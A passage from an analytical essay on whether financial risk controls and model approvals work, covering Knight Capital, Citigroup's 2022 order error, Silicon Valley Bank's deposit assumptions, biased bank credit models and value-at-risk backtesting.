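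Knight's compliance staff had been working on the market access rule for over a year by then. Before the rule took effect, they discussed the firm's systems with business and technology staff and concluded that Knight complied. They mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

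The written description was also incomplete. The September 2011 draft omitted a trading group that accounted for much of Knight's volume. The next draft, in January 2012, omitted the market-making desk, which had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October by generating quotes from leftover test data. Knight had responded to that loss by fixing that system, without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. It added the desk to the description in July 2012, a few weeks before the much larger loss.

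In March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. It said that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule requires a statement that the controls do comply. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Correct wording would have made no difference on August 1, because the chief executive would still have signed the certificate and SMARS would still have had no block.

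According to the SEC, reviewers had to spend considerable time filling gaps in the incomplete description and correcting its mistakes before they could evaluate any controls. With an accurate list of systems, they might have had time to ask about SMARS, although they might well have ticked it off like everything else. The SEC's other suggestions would have taken little effort. A written rule requiring a second person to check each installation could have helped staff find the missed server, and so could a procedure for reading the e-mails. Both are paperwork in a sense, but they require someone to check the systems themselves.

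Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The risk of such a large loss gave Knight plenty of reason to install a block without being told, so it is hard to blame its failure on weak incentives. Its staff seem to have believed they were already protected, and a year of reviews had given them no reason to doubt it.

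### Citigroup's partial block

A trading error in London ten years later is roughly comparable, because some of the automatic blocks worked. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London securities firm, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, creating a $444 billion order.

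Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe by the time the trader canceled the order. That was about 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, but less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm. Citigroup lost $48 million. It would probably have lost far more if the algorithm had sold faster, though the slow pace was not designed to catch typing errors.

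The warnings were much less effective. They appeared in a pop-up that listed 711 of them but showed only the first 18 at once. The trader could override the pop-up without reading the rest, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA fine Citigroup £61m*. A trader who sees long lists of harmless warnings every day soon learns to click through them. Citigroup's real-time monitoring also passed on internal alerts too slowly. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole, so the system could reject part of the order and send on the rest.

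Although some of Citigroup's controls worked, the FCA fined it about £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks, fined it £33.9 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) cites a breach of the rule that firms must have effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading, and of broader duties of care and risk management.

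Comparing Citigroup with Knight suggests that hard blocks work better than warnings, but these are only two cases, with different errors. At Citigroup a person typed a wrong number, while at Knight a program multiplied valid orders. A block on large orders might not have stopped Knight's program, since it sent millions of small ones. Knight needed a block on its total exposure, which the market access rule also required.

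Blocks also have drawbacks. If the threshold is too low, the software rejects legitimate trades and traders will press for exemptions. If it is too high, the software catches only extreme mistakes, though it would surely still have caught the $444 billion one. A supervisor can test a block by having the firm enter an oversized order in a test system and checking whether the software rejects it, but there is no comparable test for a signed certificate. Citigroup might have installed its blocks without any rule, because it bears the losses from bad trades, so the episode is better evidence for blocks than for the regulations that call for them.

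### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Hard blocks suit trading because they can reject an order. But Silicon Valley Bank's problem built up over several years, largely through ordinary purchases of safe government-backed bonds. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets tripled to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

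Silicon Valley Bank had a model that estimated how far the economic value of its equity (the value of its assets minus its obligations) would fall if interest rates rose by a given amount. The bank set a limit on this estimated fall and, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), had exceeded it on and off since 2017.

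The result depends heavily on how long the bank expects customers to keep their deposits. Deposits that pay little interest are worth more to a bank when rates rise, because replacing them would cost more. This gain offsets the loss on bonds, and it is larger if the bank expects the deposits to stay longer. But customers can usually withdraw whenever they like, so the expected stay is an assumption about their behavior.

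Suppose a bank has $100 million of bonds and $90 million of deposits, which leaves $10 million of equity. The duration of an asset or liability is roughly the percentage of its value that it loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the bonds have a duration of 4, a two-point rise in rates reduces their value by about 8%, or $8 million. The table shows how the bank's equity changes under two assumptions about deposits.

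| | Deposits with a duration of 2 | Deposits with a duration of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on bonds | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Offsetting gain on deposits | $3.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Net loss | $4.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Share of equity lost | 44% | 17% |

If the bank's limit were 20%, it could go from a serious breach to full compliance without selling a bond.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when it increased the assumed duration of its deposits. It based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis, which the Federal Reserve judged to be poor support. Most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to study, and rising rates tend to make customers move their money sooner. Many of its customers were young companies that spent their deposits to cover losses, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The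 change made the bank look less exposed to rising rates but didn't reduce the risk on its balance sheet. During the same year, the bank removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, because its managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce income.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for over $100 billion more the following morning, when the authorities closed the bank.

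At both Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan, a new model result made a breached limit look better while the positions stayed much the same. JPMorgan's model contained a wrong formula, which anyone who checked it could have shown. Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about deposits was a forecast, and a validator who called it too optimistic would have been offering another forecast. The bank could have tested the assumption against deposits during 2022, when they were already shrinking, but it had far less data than a lender has on defaults.

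Examiners had noticed many other problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings on its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Late in 2021 examiners criticized its planning for a cash shortage. In May 2022 they found weaknesses in its board's oversight, its risk management and its internal audit, and that summer they lowered its management rating. They were slower to act on interest rates. They knew about the breached limit from earlier examinations but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022, after the bonds had lost much of their value. Supervisors had also begun preparing an agreement committing the bank to improvements, but had not finished it by March.

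In Curti and Migueis's study of large banks, the number of open findings added little to predictions of operational losses, but a simple count would have singled out Silicon Valley Bank. The findings did not make the bank safer in time, partly because many of them were about improving plans and oversight, which the bank could work on for months while holding the same bonds. Ordering it to shorten the bonds' duration or restore the hedges would have addressed the risk directly. It would also have forced the bank to accept losses or pay for protection it might not have needed, and supervisors are understandably reluctant to order that based on an interest-rate forecast.

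The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. It also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. This last point is more open to dispute, because Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, favored stricter rules, and supervisors already had the authority to act sooner under the existing ones.

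### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Investigators chose all of these cases because something had gone wrong. When a control blocks a bad order, the only record is usually a log entry, and there is even less of a record when a validator persuades a bank not to use a poor model. The public knows that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of an order only because another part of the order got through.

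The failures alone cannot show how well a required control works. Suppose 100 brokers require a second person to check new software and 100 do not. Over ten years, two of the brokers with the check and eight of those without it suffer a runaway program, so the brokers with the check have a quarter as many accidents. Someone who read only the ten investigations might still conclude that the check is a formality, because two firms had it and failed anyway. To compare the accident rates, the reader would also need to know how many brokers of each kind had no accident, which no investigation of a single firm would include.

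After a large loss, investigators search a firm's files thoroughly and nearly always find gaps. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete for about a year before its August 2012 loss, and nothing disastrous happened for most of that time. Other brokers may have had equally poor descriptions and never lost much money. To find out whether poor files go with poor models, investigators would have to search just as thoroughly through the files of firms that did not fail.

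## European banks' approved credit models against actual defaults

Credit data cover loans that were repaid as well as loans that defaulted, so researchers can use them to calculate error rates, which they cannot do by investigating single losses. In Europe, researchers can also use the data to test how well official approval works, because supervisors had to approve many of the models before banks could use them to calculate capital.

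### How a lower estimate saves capital

Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that took effect in 2007, let banks choose how to set the risk weights on their loans. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a German company normally had a fixed risk weight of 100%. A bank using the model-based approach instead entered its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default into a formula that produced the risk weight. The required capital was meant to cover losses in all but about one year in a thousand, so it was much larger than the loss the bank expected in a normal year.

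The table applies both approaches to an unsecured loan of €10 million, with required capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets.

| | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | €10 million | €800,000 |
| Model, probability of default 0.54% | 76% | €7.6 million | about €610,000 |
| Model, probability of default 0.38% | 65% | €6.5 million | about €520,000 |

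If the true probability of default is 0.54% and the bank reports 0.38%, the bank needs about €90,000 less capital for the same borrower. It can use the money to support more lending or pay it out to shareholders, but then it has less to absorb losses if many borrowers default.

### Germany's gradual switch

Only 45 of 1,603 German banks, generally the largest, applied to use the model-based approach. They had to switch one portfolio at a time, usually over five years or less. Supervisors examined the models for each portfolio and approved them only if the bank had already used them internally for at least three years. Some approvals took longer because the bank had too little data or the supervisors had too many models to check. For several years, therefore, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some of its loans but not for others. It reported estimates for both groups because it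 needed them to get the remaining models approved.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to test the approved models. The study circulated in working papers from 2014 and appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. The data came from the German central bank's register of exposures of at least €1.5 million. They recorded the estimate for each loan at the end of each year from 2008 to 2012 and checked whether the borrower defaulted in the next four quarters. All the loans in the table below came from the 45 banks.

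| | Loans under model-based rules | Loans still under fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight from the formula | 49% | 59% (hypothetical) |
| Average initial write-off, as a share of the loan | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The approved models underestimated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points on average. Behn and colleagues had estimated the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in their January 2015 working paper. For loans still under fixed rules, the banks slightly overestimated default rates.

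Those averages compare different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two or more of these banks under different rules. Such a firm is equally likely to default on each loan, since a default on one generally triggers default on the others. But estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the bank's required capital. The result held after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

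The evidence on losses changed somewhat between versions. The 2015 paper reported higher loss rates for loans under the model-based approach. In the 2021 version, Behn and colleagues found that initial write-offs were similar for both groups of loans, but final losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher under the model-based approach once they included banks' later corrections to whole portfolios. In both versions, the loans with lower risk weights were at least as risky as the others.

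Interest rates suggest that banks knew this. The register does not record rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment schedules and firms' accounts for about 11,800 yearly observations. Banks charged more for loans under the model-based approach, even to the same firm in the same year. A bank that charges a firm more than a competitor does, while reporting a lower probability of default, may well believe the firm is riskier than it reports. But it may also charge more because its loan has weaker collateral or the firm has few other lenders.

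### Where the errors were largest

Under the formula, a small reduction in the probability of default lowers the capital requirement most when that probability is already low. Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by estimated probability of default and calculated the capital needed for an unsecured loan of €100.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults divided by estimate | Capital using the estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
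|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

They estimated that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of the increase came from the group with the lowest estimates.

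Random error would produce some of this pattern even if no bank had a motive to underestimate, because the lowest estimates include many that are low by chance. But chance should also make the highest estimates too high, and in these data they were still slightly too low. Two other tests avoid the problem by comparing different banks' estimates for the same firm. Banks with less capital and banks that depended more on lending for their income reported lower probabilities of default. The largest banks, however, tended to report higher probabilities than smaller ones, which does not fit the simple explanation that the most sophisticated banks exploited the rules most.

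Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the model-based approach. Supervisors might have noticed if they had. Banks underestimated defaults more on new loans. Behn and colleagues compared loans under the model-based approach granted in the year after the reform with those granted in the year before. By 2010, the estimates for the newer loans fell short of actual defaults by about 1 percentage point more than the estimates for the older ones. Loans under fixed rules showed no such difference.

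Behn and colleagues suggest that bankers may have left out unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Supervisors approved the model, but they could hardly check every judgment that staff entered into it. The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky slightly better than the others did. Their main fault was that they set the probabilities of default too low.

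Banks wanted approval for the models in both groups, so they had to document and test all of them. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether documentation improves a model. It mainly measures what happened when a model's estimates began to determine how much capital a bank had to hold. Approved models also had to pass a yearly validation, and banks were supposed to adjust any model whose estimates did not match actual defaults, but these checks did not remove the bias.

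### The financial crisis and other explanations

Models that rely on past data should underestimate defaults in a recession and overestimate them in a recovery, so the crisis probably explains much of the early shortfall. In 2008 the approved models' average estimate was that 1.5% of loans would default, and 3.1% did. By 2010 the estimate was 2.0% and the actual rate was 2.3%. Global Credit Data (2026), a consortium of banks that pools lending data, reports that defaults by large companies are usually below banks' estimates, except among the safest borrowers during the 2008 crisis. Behn and colleagues also found the largest errors among the safest borrowers.

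But the crisis also affected the loans under fixed rules, and the same banks' estimates for those loans were much closer to actual defaults. The two groups' errors differed by 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still by 1.0 point in 2012, well into Germany's recovery. A recession also cannot easily explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same firm in the same year.

A more innocent explanation is that the most optimistic bank tends to win the customer. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's probability of default at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The first needs the least capital and can offer the best terms, so its estimate enters the register. Banks could then underestimate risk on average without trying to. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, though they thought the higher interest rates counted against it.

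They also considered whether the rules were too rigid, because banks needed permission to change an approved model. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But the mismatch between risk weights and losses was greater in the advanced version of the approach, where banks also estimated how much they would lose after a default.

Supervisors may have missed the problem because they examined models one at a time, with far fewer defaults in each, and did not see the loans' interest rates. Behn and colleagues had the whole register and several years of hindsight. They did not accuse the banks of fraud.

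### Different estimates for the same borrower

American syndicated loans provide an independent check, because several banks lend to one borrower together and should give similar estimates of its risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the price of the loan, which suggests that the estimates contained less information. A 2014 version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, reported differences in average probability of default of up to 1 percentage point between banks' portfolios.

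This evidence from loans that banks made jointly supports the German finding about poorly capitalized banks. But Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect for large, risky and opaque borrowers, while in Germany the errors were largest for borrowers that looked safest.

Other studies put more emphasis on honest disagreement as a reason banks' estimates differ. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks' risk estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, linked such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. When two banks have different estimates for the same firm, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The German study is more informative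 because it also counts defaults.

### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. At the beginning of 2016, it began reviewing the models they used to calculate capital, working with national supervisors. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They concentrated on the most important credit models, so the results are not representative of all the banks' models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings. About 30% of those from on-site investigations were high-severity.

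For models covering consumers and small businesses, 67% of investigations produced at least one high-severity finding about the probability of default. Many of these models did not separate safe borrowers from risky ones well enough, but more than 70% of the investigations found no severe problem in how banks calculated past default rates. Banks had more trouble with loans to larger companies and other banks, where 96% of investigations produced a high-severity finding. Defaults on these loans are rare, so banks often had to use outside data.

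The review led to 253 supervisory decisions, including some still in preparation when the report appeared. About 74% of them contained at least one limitation, which restricts how a bank may use a model or changes the model's result. For example, the ECB can order a bank to multiply its probabilities of default by a set factor until the bank fixes a fault. The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with model changes approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets under the reviewed models by 12%, or about €275 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need roughly €22 billion of extra capital.

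A limitation immediately affects how much capital is behind a bank's loans, unlike a missing signature or an incomplete file. But the 12% reflects the inspectors' judgment of how far requirements were too low, plus the effect of the approved changes. It does not measure how many more borrowers defaulted than the models had predicted. The 12% is much smaller than the 76% that Behn and colleagues calculated for unsecured German corporate loans, but this does not prove that models had improved, because the two figures cover different loans, risks and years, and the German one includes the crisis.

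The ECB noticed that it often required banks to document, analyze and justify their choices better where the rules let them design their own approach, but was more likely to require a change to the model where the rules were more prescriptive, as in calculating the default rate. An inspector can recalculate a default rate and tell the bank that its figure is wrong. Telling a bank that it chose the wrong method is harder when the rules allow several, so the inspector asks for a better explanation.

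This fits Krawiec's argument that ambiguous rules encourage symbolic compliance. Requests for documentation can still matter, because a bank that cannot justify its method may have to replace it. When a breach of the rules led to too little capital, the ECB immediately imposed a limitation or required a more cautious calculation, without waiting for better documentation.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to these corrections. It attributed some findings to unclear guidance or to national authorities' different readings of the rules. In other cases, inspectors had compared a bank's methods with draft standards that were not yet in force. A bank could therefore receive a finding for a method that its previous supervisor had accepted, so the 5,800 findings should not all be read as modeling errors. However, the ECB was judging its own project and had reason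 to present it as a success.

Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, studied 267 model inspections from 2014 to 2020 that ended in a limitation. The severity of the findings explained how much the limitation raised risk-weighted assets, but their number did not. The most serious problems mainly concerned the data that banks fed into their models. Some link with severity was inevitable, because inspectors grade a finding partly by its effect on required capital, so the result for the number of findings is more useful. It agrees with what Curti and Migueis found at US banks.

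Data management directly affects a credit model's estimates. If a bank's database omits some old defaults, the past default rate calculated from it will be too low, and so will any probability of default based on that rate. Better records would improve this model more than a longer description of its theory would.

### Estimates and defaults since 2017

The approved models look much better in more recent data. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates with actual defaults for small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. The estimated probability of default was on average 1.5 times the actual default rate, and in every year it was between 1.2 and 1.9 times the actual rate.

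An average can hide banks whose estimates are too low, and one bank's extra capital does not protect another bank's depositors. In a typical year, the banks near the bottom of the range had estimates of only about half their default rates. Casellina and colleagues therefore tested each rating grade, a group of borrowers to whom a bank assigns similar risk. With n borrowers and an estimated probability of default PD, a grade failed if its default rate reached

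PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n).

If defaults were independent and the estimate correct, a grade would fail the test only about 5% of the time. One grade had 9,493 borrowers and an estimated default rate of 1.54%, which implies about 146 defaults. In fact 166 borrowers defaulted, just enough to exceed the limit of about 166, so the default risk on about €29 billion of loans counted as underestimated.

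By this test, banks had underestimated the risk of 16.7% of the loans by value. The share was 26% in 2018 and 12% in 2024. But defaults tend to happen at the same time, and bad years often follow one another. After allowing for both, Casellina and colleagues put the share at about 3%. The banks' ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets averaged about 16%, and correcting the low estimates would have reduced it by 0.04 to 0.1 percentage points.

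Casellina and colleagues think that better data and larger safety margins in the estimates probably contributed to the improvement. European rules now require banks to add such margins where their data or methods are weak. However, the study has no comparison group like the one in Germany, and the period it covers includes no financial crisis on the scale of 2008. Governments also guaranteed loans during the pandemic, and many borrowers could postpone payments. Estimates exceeded defaults by the most in 2021. A probability of default should reflect both good and bad years, so in calm years it should exceed the default rate.

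The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026), which writes common rules for EU banks, allowed for this by comparing banks' estimated probabilities of default with average default rates over ten years. The estimates were still higher on average than the default rates for every type of loan it examined. Banks' estimates for companies had also moved closer together since 2015. But banks with higher default rates did not always report clearly higher estimates, so the estimates still varied for reasons other than risk.

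Supervisors also told the EBA that they considered nearly half of individual banks' estimates adequate and, in several types of portfolio, about 10 to 13% unjustifiably low. They rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. In September 2025, some banks were still using models that only partly complied with rules they were supposed to meet by January 2022. Some had not finished rebuilding their models. Others had finished but were waiting for a supervisor's permission to use the new version, so the approval process kept an older and possibly worse model in use.

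International rules now depend less on every model being accurate. The final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, raised the minimum probability of default that banks may use for some loans. It also added an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement below the one set by the standard approach. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favored simpler rules combined with strong capital standards. A floor works even if supervisors fail to notice that an estimate is too low. But it can require a bank with safe loans to hold more capital than their risk justifies, which model-based rules were supposed to prevent.

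## Trading-risk models whose errors are counted

Trading desks calculate their profit or loss every day, and supervisors have used those results in capital rules since the late 1990s. A bank that uses its own value-at-risk model to calculate capital for trading must count the days on which it lost more than the model estimated. If there are too many, its required capital goes up. The compliance record is therefore a count of the model's failures, which a better description of the model won't reduce.

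### From exceptions to capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for bank capital. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with a one-day value-at-risk that should cover losses on 99% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions in the last 250 trading days, about a year. Its required capital is its ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier that depends on the count.

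| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

A bank with a ten-day value-at-risk of $10 million would need $30 million of capital in the green zone and $40 million in the red zone. According to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), US rules kept these multipliers but also applied them to a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a period of market stress.

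The Committee chose the increases to bring capital back to roughly what an accurate model would require. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the estimate covers only 98% of days. If daily results followed a normal distribution, an estimate covering 99% would be about 1.14 times as large, so the multiplier would need to rise from 3 to about 3.4.

In the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, and it should document and explain each exception. The Committee's list of possible explanations ranges from a wrong formula to bad luck. In the red zone, the Committee wanted the increase to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

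### What a year of data can reveal

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The expected number of exceptions is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. The chance of none is 8.1%, and the chances of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions. If 100 banks had perfect models, about 11 of them would leave the green zone in a typical year through bad luck.

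The same formula works for inaccurate models if the daily chance of an exception is changed.

| Share of days the estimate really covers | Expected exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% has twice as many exceptions as it should, but still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. If results are normally distributed, its estimates are about 12% too low, and those of a model that covers 97% are about 19% too low. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. If four exceptions were enough to leave the green zone, 24% of correct models would fail and 26% of models that cover 98% of days would still pass.

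A supervisor would need about six years of data, or 1,500 trading days, to catch the 98% model reliably. In that time a correct model should have about 15 exceptions and the 98% model about 30. A supervisor who rejected any model with 22 or more would reject a correct model about 5% of the time and accept the 98% model about 5% of the time. By then the bank would probably have changed both its positions and its model.

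Large errors show up much sooner. If results are normally distributed, a model that reports half the correct figure should have exceptions on about 12% of days, reaching five exceptions in about two months. For comparison, JPMorgan's reported figure fell by roughly half when it switched models in 2012.

### Events too rare to count

The formula that sets European banks' capital for loans aims to cover losses in all but about one year in a thousand. Nobody can back-test it the way they can a trading-risk model, because each year provides only one observation.

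Suppose a bank estimates the size of loss that it should exceed only once in 1,000 years, and then has ten years without a larger loss. If the estimate is correct, the chance of this is 0.999^10, or about 99%. If such losses actually happen once in 100 years, the chance is still 0.99^10, or about 90%. Ten years without such a loss therefore barely help a supervisor tell which frequency is right. To be 95% confident that the frequency is no higher than once in 1,000 years, the supervisor would need about 3,000 years without such a loss, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%.

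Combining 100 banks over 30 years would also give 3,000 annual results, but these would be far from independent because many banks lose money in the same crises. Daily data do not help much. A bank can use them to estimate losses on ordinary bad days, but to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, it has to assume how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Counting two or three exceptions a year can hardly test that assumption.

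### Too cautious in calm markets, too low in crises

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) compared daily value-at-risk estimates with trading results at six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions (daily losses larger than the estimate) in total, whereas correct models would have produced about 36. At four of the banks, the average estimate was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

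Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. At three banks, losses on exception days exceeded the estimate by an average of more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results. The count doesn't reflect the size of these losses, because a loss $1 above the estimate and a loss $100 million above it are each recorded as one exception.

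The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the next decade. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected exceptions from the public reports of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Some years had almost no exceptions and others had far too many, which averaged out to 0.54 per quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from correct models. The table converts the results of three studies to a common scale, on which a correct model would score 1.

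| Study | Period | Exceptions per 100 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | August to October 1998 | 3.6 |
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | Rest of their sample | 0.06 |
| Begley and colleagues | 2002 to 2006 | 0.14 |
| Begley and colleagues | 2007 to 2009 | 2.4 |
| Begley and colleagues | 2010 to 2013 | 0.24 |
| Abboud and colleagues | January to March 2020 | About 10 |

Slow updating explains much of this. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. On average, the banks' models used about three years of market history, updated with a lag of about a month. When markets became turbulent in mid-2007, most of that history came from calm years. At two of the banks, value-at-risk rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses.

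Both studies of US banks tested a much simpler alternative to the banks' models, which forecast volatility from recent swings in a bank's own trading results, without information about its positions. In the earlier study, its loss estimates were lower on average than the banks', but the losses beyond them were no larger in total. In the later study, it was more accurate than the banks' models before and during the crisis. However, managers could not have used it to identify risky positions, and O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' own estimates better predicted how much the next day's results would swing.

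The rules contributed to the slow updating by requiring estimates to reflect at least a year of market volatility. That requirement also had a benefit, because it kept the capital banks had to hold from changing sharply with every shift in the market.

### Banks short of capital

Begley and colleagues also asked whether banks understated their risk when capital was scarce. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so its exceptions should still come on 1% of days. They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity-to-assets ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. The link was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is harder.

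They estimated, under simplifying assumptions, that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. Suppose the correct ten-day figure is $10 million and the bank reports $8 million. In the green zone it needs $24 million of capital instead of $30 million. If its results are normally distributed, its model covers losses on about 97% of days, so after a full year its multiplier would average about 3.6 and its capital requirement would rise to about $29 million. Even in the red zone it would need only $32 million. The higher multiplier removes most of the saving, but only after the exceptions have accumulated, so a bank that badly needs capital today might still understate its risk. The stronger deterrent is probably that supervisors can investigate the model or forbid the bank to use it.

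Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks that already had four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters could expect to end up in the yellow zone anyway, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group. Exceptions also tend to cluster for innocent reasons. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that exceptions in the past ten business days helped predict new ones. A bank with an outdated model could lose money, end up with less capital and keep having exceptions without anyone intending to deceive supervisors. Begley and colleagues tried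 to account for this by controlling for earlier exceptions. They also found that reported risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little capital, which is harder to explain by bad luck. Some gaming seems likely, but the 20% figure is a rough estimate of its size.

### Supervisors suspend the penalty in March 2020

Markets moved even more violently at the start of the pandemic than in 2008. The S&P 500 index of US shares fell 12% in one day, whereas in 2007–09 it fell by more than 6% on only about one day in 100. Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve counted 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 at nine of the largest banks the Fed supervised, when correct models would have had about six. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* reports that, in a different group of eight banks, five had at least six exceptions in that quarter alone, enough for the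 yellow zone.

US regulators first capped the multipliers at their end-of-2019 values. They later excluded every exception between March 6 and March 27 from the count. The cap lowered banks' capital requirement for market risk by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. Regulators feared that higher requirements would make banks lend less and trade less with customers just when markets needed that lending and trading.

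They also argued that the models were not to blame. Abboud and colleagues applied several standard models to a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best had 6 exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11, while the banks averaged 6.3 on much more complicated portfolios. This is good evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but not that the banks' estimates were high enough, since the alternatives failed too.

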